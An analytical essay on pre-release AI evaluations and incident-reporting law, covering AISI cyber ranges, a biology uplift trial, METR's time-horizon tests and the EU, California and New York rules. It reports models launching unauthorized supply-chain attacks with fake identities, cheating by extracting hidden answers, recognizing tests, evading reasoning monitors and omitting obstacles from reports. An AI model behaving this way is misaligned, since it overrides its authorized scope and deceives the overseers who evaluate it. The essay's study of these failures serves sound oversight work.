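Developers can look for dangerous behaviour before a model has any customers. A behavioural evaluation judges a system by what it does in chosen situations, so testers can run one without understanding how the model works. Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to break into companies. Using a test as a warning takes five steps:

1. Testers set the model a task, such as breaking into a simulated network.
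2. They score it, for example by counting the runs in which it succeeds.
3. They compare the score with a threshold that the developer chose beforehand.
4. Somebody infers from the score what criminals could do to real companies with the model.
5. The developer decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Most of the difficulty with tests before release is inferring what would happen in real use from what happened in a simulation. An auditor of mortgage decisions has to infer very little, because her records describe real applicants.

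The decision also depends on what the developer assumes when the results are unclear. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI therefore expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. If it had assumed that Astra was safe until tests proved otherwise, it could have continued those activities with the same test results.

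Some evaluations test what a model can do, and others test what it tends to do. A model that can do something won't necessarily do it. If a model breaks into a simulated network even once, it has the ability, but a failed attempt doesn't rule that ability out. The testers may have given the model too little time or poor tools, or the model may have performed below its ability. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual limits on computing changes how capable models appear.

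Tests of a model's tendencies go wrong for other reasons. A model that behaves well in one situation may behave badly in another, so the result depends on which situations the testers thought of and whether the model distinguishes them from real use.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

OpenAI's o3 model had beaten most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, so it seemed likely to help novices too. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

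Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, a type not known to cause disease. The researchers gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how to do it. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). They also got further on average, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences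 and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues measured outcomes without waiting for a catastrophe. They counted what people achieved, compared the results with a control group's, and did not have to examine the models. The trial also shows that a model's test score can be a poor guide to how much it helps people in practice, because people who could consult o3 did no better on the main outcome than people who couldn't.

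This result is less reassuring than it sounds because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled people's odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

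The models were also out of date by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst the most advanced models could do. A real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials the researchers supplied, but might have more training and more than eight weeks.

### A simulated company network

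Testers can measure hacking ability much faster than laboratory skills, because the model does the hacking itself. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of a range called The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

AISI later spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with three separate Windows networks and no deliberately planted way in. The model starts without login credentials and has to recover a scrambled version of the password for the research network's main administrator account. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs from AISI's tests, and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest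 cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. That rate is still very high, and a cost of $168 per attack would deter few criminals.

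A real attack would be harder than this test, in which AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and no security staff were watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in between. But AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The test may therefore overstate what a model could do alone against a well-guarded company and understate what a skilled criminal could do with the model's help.

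Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to strengthen their defences but warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's more reassuring evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI, however, saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two groups may define "hardened" differently, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. Still, anyone who relied on Irregular's result alone could have underestimated the model.

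AISI was also surprised, because it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. OpenAI's models went from never solving the range to solving it every time, like the jump in the example of the 20-step attack. Testers may get earlier warning of such a jump if they record how far each failed run got, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory.

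### Attacks that nobody requested

A model that can break into a network may never do so unless someone tells it to. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It then built a test to measure how often other models would do something similar.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an agent puts malicious code into software that its target uses. They had a language model write 100 scenarios in which an agent is partway through a difficult hacking exercise against a named target, has failed in its earlier attempts, and seems to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, including the people who maintain open-source software,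 so the agent could not hurt anyone. The researchers ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks turned off.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. GPT-6 Astra sometimes created fake identities, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

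The researchers then took the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra outside its limits in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Without that sentence, the agent asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission.

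The 29% is not a harm rate, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and it is unclear how often agents in real use face anything similar. OpenAI's safeguards would probably also have blocked much of the behaviour. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because both faced the same kind of scenario.

Even the comparison between models depends on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope, which is nearly the opposite of what AISI found. Both findings could be right if GPT-6 Astra is more obedient in ordinary work but more dangerous when it is stuck on a hard problem and its instructions are ambiguous.

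AISI could write its scenarios because it had already seen agents behave this way. The test can warn people about the next model, but only because someone recorded the behaviour in an earlier one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the detection of failures that no earlier model has shown an "urgent and open technical question".

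AISI's incident also shows that testing itself can be dangerous, as do the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Testers can prevent such accidents by simulating everything, as Souly and colleagues did, but a capable model may then notice that its surroundings are fake.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, using a statistic called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got very different results depending on how it scored the cheating:

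| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The test was becoming too easy, like an exam on which most of the class gets nearly everything right, so that the marks no longer show how much the best students know. After METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

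To judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

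AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can reduce it by fixing the flaws that models exploit and by writing harder tasks, but both take time. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a cyber range that OpenAI's best models already solve every time.

### Models that recognize tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is a more serious problem for tests of what a model tends to do. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to train models not to break rules secretly. The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

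Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of tasks unless it recognizes that it is being tested, in which case it behaves perfectly. If it recognizes 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of their runs. If the next version recognizes 99% of tests, they will see it in 0.1%. The model will appear ten times safer, although it behaves no better in real use.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its attacks in AISI's test by reasoning that the targets were simulated, so it might have been more careful with real ones. Souly and colleagues still found its behaviour concerning. In some runs it attacked a target that it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed that a 64-character code had 63 characters and must therefore be fake, so its claims that the targets were simulated may sometimes have been excuses.

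Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the safety document that OpenAI published with those models, quotes the company as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This matters because testers often learn from that reasoning that a model suspects it is being tested.

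METR was partly reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to hide them. It said evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule this out, which they don't get in a traditional pre-release test.

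O'Neil's approach works for lending partly because a lender cannot alter its past decisions when an auditor arrives, whereas a model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators can instead study the model in ordinary use, as researchers did with Volkswagen's cars, but by then it can already cause harm. To learn before release why a model is behaving well, they may have to examine its internal workings, which nobody can yet do reliably.

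### OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra

Behavioural tests can still be useful despite these weaknesses. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026 partly because the model had trouble staying within its authorized limits. The company also wanted it to communicate better with users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

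OpenAI had a strong reason to release the model because it was competing with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI held it back because of its bad tendencies, although the company did not have a full explanation of how the network worked. If the model's ability to recognize tests had already hidden every bad tendency, OpenAI would have had no evidence to act on.

The case is weaker evidence that OpenAI has a dependable rule for such decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement, but OpenAI's September explanation doesn't show how good a model had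 to be to be released.

GPT-6 Astra was also already available when AISI published its results on unrequested attacks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block such attacks. This may well be reasonable, but it means a company can cancel one release and continue with another after the same kind of warning.

### Checking predictions against events

To find out whether a test gives reliable warnings, people need a record of testers' predictions compared with later events. They can already make this comparison for a few predictions about AI.

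Before Hong and colleagues' trial, subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it, so they had overestimated both how many people would succeed and how much AI would help. AISI instead underestimated AI when it predicted that Zero Energy would outlast every model released in 2026. Shifting every forecast in the same direction would not correct both errors.

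METR made a more modest prediction, which held up better. After testing GPT-5, it judged that small further improvements were unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of control. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found an improvement in line with the earlier trend and again judged the risk low. Because METR was comparing one evaluation with another, the result supports its forecast of how capable the next model would be, but is much weaker evidence of how well its tests predict harm.

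A developer who acts on a warning also loses the chance to find out whether the warning was right. Since OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody will learn what it would have done on customers' computers. Developers can partly solve this problem by predicting less serious events that they don't expect to prevent entirely. For example, a company could forecast how many times per million tasks its agents will exceed their authority, release the model with monitoring, and publish the forecast alongside the observed rate.

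OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says the simulation drew on more than 54,000 internal cases. The company knows how many tasks its agents perform, so it could calculate the real rate of misaligned behaviour and compare it with the forecast. It would also need monitors that catch most violations. Otherwise, the forecast and the measured rate could both be too low, and the forecast could look accurate.

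In an invented example, testers flag 10 of 40 models as dangerous before release, then follow all 40 for a year. The warnings are clearly informative, because 6 of the 10 flagged models (60%) cause a serious incident, compared with 3 of the other 30 (10%).

But the test caught only 6 of the 9 models that caused incidents, or 67%. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to deploy or wait, waiting was better only if the test caught more than about 71% of dangerous systems. With only nine such models to measure from, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, so even a record of 40 models would not settle whether the company should wait.

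Such a record would be most useful for dangers that have smaller versions with the same cause, like the leaks at a refinery. If tests reliably predicted which agents would break into other companies' computers, people would have good reason to trust those tests about larger break-ins. That success would give them much less reason to trust a biology test. For pandemics, researchers could repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with newer models and more people, and check whether cheaper tests had predicted the results. They would have to keep doing this, because a test that predicted one model's behaviour well might fail on a later model that recognized the test.

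## What the law requires to be reported, and when

Outsiders can check an AI company's forecasts against later events only if someone tells them what happened. The European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report serious incidents to a government office. Nearly all of these reporting rules are confirmed-harm triggers, which apply only once harm has occurred. A pre-harm trigger applies when someone sees a dangerous event, whether or not harm has followed.

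| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | A national regulator or the EU's AI Office | In force, but with almost nothing to apply to until December 2027 |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the event | The AI Office | In force for companies that signed it |
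| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | A new state office, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

### Europe's definition and its delay

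The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists these as a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadline depends on which of these has happened, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

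The clause on fundamental rights could cover a mortgage model that discriminates, which neither American law would cover. The clause on infrastructure requires the disruption to be irreversible, so it might not cover a blackout that engineers fixed by the evening, even if the blackout revealed a weakness that could cause a much longer one.

Only providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, have this duty to report. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define these systems and set requirements for them. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses like hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duty to report wasn't postponed, and the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus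 Regulation on AI*. But a provider can hardly owe a report on a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply. Even then, a system that was on sale before those rules applied will generally be exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

General-purpose models come under separate rules, which the EU did not postpone. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Companies that signed it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, which let anyone who has them run the model), even if nobody has been hurt.

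### Four triggers in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
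3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth triggers a report before harm occurs. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is not another such trigger, because it applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident.

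The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't kill or injure anyone, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion, so only the fourth trigger could have applied. The agents were taking a hacking test, not a test designed to make them deceive OpenAI, and they exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated. A lawyer could argue either way about whether they deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk. The main American law written for such incidents may therefore not have required a report.

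A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. For the smallest company in that category, with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition of an incident but gives developers less time to report one, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, according to New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed allowing 15 days and requiring reports only of definite incidents, but legislators got her to accept the stricter version, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The office that receives the reports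 will be part of the Department of Financial Services and will be funded by fees on developers, according to New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

"Reasonable belief" lowers the standard of proof, but the developer must still believe that someone has been hurt. A developer that reasonably believes someone has stolen its weights doesn't have to report the theft until it reasonably believes that the theft has hurt someone.

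In such cases, what triggers the duty to report matters far more than the deadline. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in March, and the developer notices at once. In September somebody uses the copy in an attack that injures people, and in November the police tell the developer about the connection. The developer then has 15 days to report to California and three days to report to New York, so both states learn of the theft about eight months after the developer did.

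### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They drew up their own framework for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor asks about eight things in turn:

1. **Cause.** Was AI a factor?
2. **Scope.** Does existing law exclude the incident, for example because it was military?
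3. **Immediate danger.** Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these is enough to escalate, even without harm.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm.** What kind of harm happened, and was it severe or catastrophic?
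6. **Spread.** Does containing it take more than one country?
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss.** Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The assessor then escalates the incident, issues a lesser alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
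| Grok users made sexualized images of people without their consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users showed signs of serious psychological distress | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation for chatbots to learn | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert |
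| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents where AI's role was clear. The Grok images and the chatbot distress qualified only because the fourth criterion let the assessors judge many small harms together.

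Even then, the result depended on judgement. Gomez and colleagues report that both cases passed the severity test, but that neither reached the "severe" level in any single category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions, so another assessor could reasonably have discarded both.

Gomez and colleagues apparently discarded the ricin plot before applying the criterion for immediate danger, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This is another weakness of the framework, which would probably also have discarded a case where a poisoner used an open-weight model on a private machine.

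Ten cases are too few to show how often such a framework fails, especially when its designers also chose and judged the cases. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the judgement calls, and suggest exercises with other assessors. They also included few unimportant incidents, so the exercise provides little evidence about false alarms. They ran the cases through their own framework, so their criticisms of the AI Act and SB 53 rest mainly on reading those laws.

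They find four patterns that lead to missed incidents:

1. Laws wait for confirmed harm, even when a developer could see the danger earlier.
2. Laws assess each incident alone, so small harms never add up.
3. Some thresholds are impractical to test. To apply the EU's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would first have to list every relevant law and work out what a violation of each looks like in its data.
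4. Laws assume that harm comes in separate events.

### When the developer sees the danger but not the injury

If the law requires reports only of confirmed harm, a developer whose logs show that a user got expert help with a pathogen has nothing to report, because it can't see what the user does next. A hospital may see the patients months later, but it doesn't know about the conversation and so has no reason to ask the developer. Gomez and colleagues add that developers are usually the only ones to see the danger at this stage and have the least incentive to report it.

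They would require a report before any harm occurs if three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely unless someone acts, and nobody can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The second condition is hard to assess because nobody has a sound way to estimate how likely a given conversation is to lead to an attack.

Their account of SB 53 slightly overstates the strength of the law. They write that a theft of weights counts if it results in death, bodily injury or damage to property, but that wording comes from the statute's whistleblower protections. The incident-reporting section covers only death and bodily injury, so a theft that led only to large financial losses would not meet the first trigger.

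They are a little too harsh on two other points. They criticize the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion for missing moderately severe incidents, but it applies only to the second trigger, and a single injury is enough for the first and third. They also leave out a rule that requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Officials could learn of a danger from these summaries before anyone is hurt, although each company assesses itself.

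### Harm without an incident

Gomez and colleagues' main example of a standing condition is the distress that OpenAI found among ChatGPT users. It has no starting date and no single event to report. SB 53 would miss most harm of this kind. If 500 people killed themselves after separate conversations with the same chatbot, the deaths would not arise from "a single incident", and probably none would meet any of the four triggers. Europe's definition could cover each death, since one death is enough, but it would not cover milder distress, however many people had it.

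Dropping the requirement for a single event would create the opposite problem. People use chatbots every day in nearly every country, so a rule that applied whenever some users were in distress would always apply. Officials would receive constant alerts and soon ignore them.

Laws that require a report only after harm is confirmed can miss the events that come before a catastrophe, so people in AI safety have more reason to worry about them. Rules built around single events are a greater concern for people in AI ethics, because they miss everyday harm to large numbers of people. Current laws are best suited to a sudden accident with identifiable victims, which is not the main concern of either group.

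### A list of events to report at once

Gomez and colleagues took their third criterion from the International Health Regulations. These require governments to notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and any new human influenza. Governments don't have to estimate the chance of an epidemic first, because experts made that judgement when they wrote the list of diseases.

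One problem with such a list is false alarms. Suppose that people have a billion conversations with a chatbot in a month, and in 20 of them it gives real help with a biological weapon. A detector that catches 18 of these and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a million would produce about 1,018 reports, of which fewer than 2% would be real. If each report took an official a day to check, the government would need about 50 full-time officials for one company. The company could check the reports first, but then it would decide which ones the government sees.

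Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already burden the people who monitor AI systems. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, humans reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Theft of model weights is a much better candidate for the list. Few companies have weights that could help someone cause a catastrophe, so even requiring them to report every suspected theft would produce few reports.

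A list also leaves out whatever its drafters didn't foresee. COVID-19 was not on the health regulations' list when it appeared. The regulations partly solve this by requiring governments to report an unlisted event if they answer yes to at least two of four questions, such as whether it is unusual and whether it could spread abroad. An AI law could do the same, but companies would then again have to judge their own incidents.

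Reporting early can also harm whoever does it. Days after scientists in South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from the region. A developer that expects to be penalized in a similar way may decide that a suspicious event isn't on the list of events it must report.

### Grouping and tolerances

EU financial firms have to group computer failures that share a root cause. One of the thresholds for a major incident is 100,000 affected clients. If a faulty update causes 30 outages at a bank, each affecting 5,000 different clients, every outage is below the threshold, but together they affect 150,000 clients.

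To apply this to AI, someone must decide which failures share a cause. That was easy for the Grok images, because they all came from one feature. It is harder if a chatbot encourages one user's delusions and another's eating disorder, since engineers may not know whether the same fault is responsible. This is one of the few cases where measuring harm may require some understanding of the system. If regulators avoid the problem by defining causes very broadly, nearly every incident will fall into the same group.

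Banks expect some fraud every week, compare it with the usual level, and escalate when it exceeds a tolerance they set in advance. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for ongoing AI harms. Companies would first agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously. Regulators could then set the levels that require a report. At present, OpenAI counts signs of psychosis and Anthropic counts "disempowerment", so nobody can compare their figures.

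A reporting limit is easy to set if there are enough cases. Suppose a chatbot normally has 500 conversations a week that reinforce a user's delusions. If the cases are independent, chance alone moves this number by about √500, or 22. A limit of 567, which is above normal by three times that amount, would cause a false alarm less than once in ten years. For a small chatbot with 5 such conversations a week, the equivalent limit is about 12, so the rate would have to more than double before the company had to report anything.

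A tolerance also treats the existing level of harm as acceptable. A company whose rate starts high and stays there never has to report. If the regulator resets the normal level every year, a rate that rises by 10% a year will double in about seven years without exceeding the tolerance. A fixed ceiling would prevent this, but somebody would have to decide how many people a chatbot may harm, which is an ethical question they couldn't settle by monitoring.

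A legislature would need two kinds of reporting rule to cover both ongoing harms and harms that can happen only once. Tolerances, which require a report when harms exceed their normal number, don't work for an AI-assisted pandemic because there is no normal number to compare it with. A list of events that must be reported immediately can cover a pandemic, but it would miss an ongoing harm that has no distinct event to trigger a report.

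Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the current laws work. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. The Legislature and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state's first annual summary, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).
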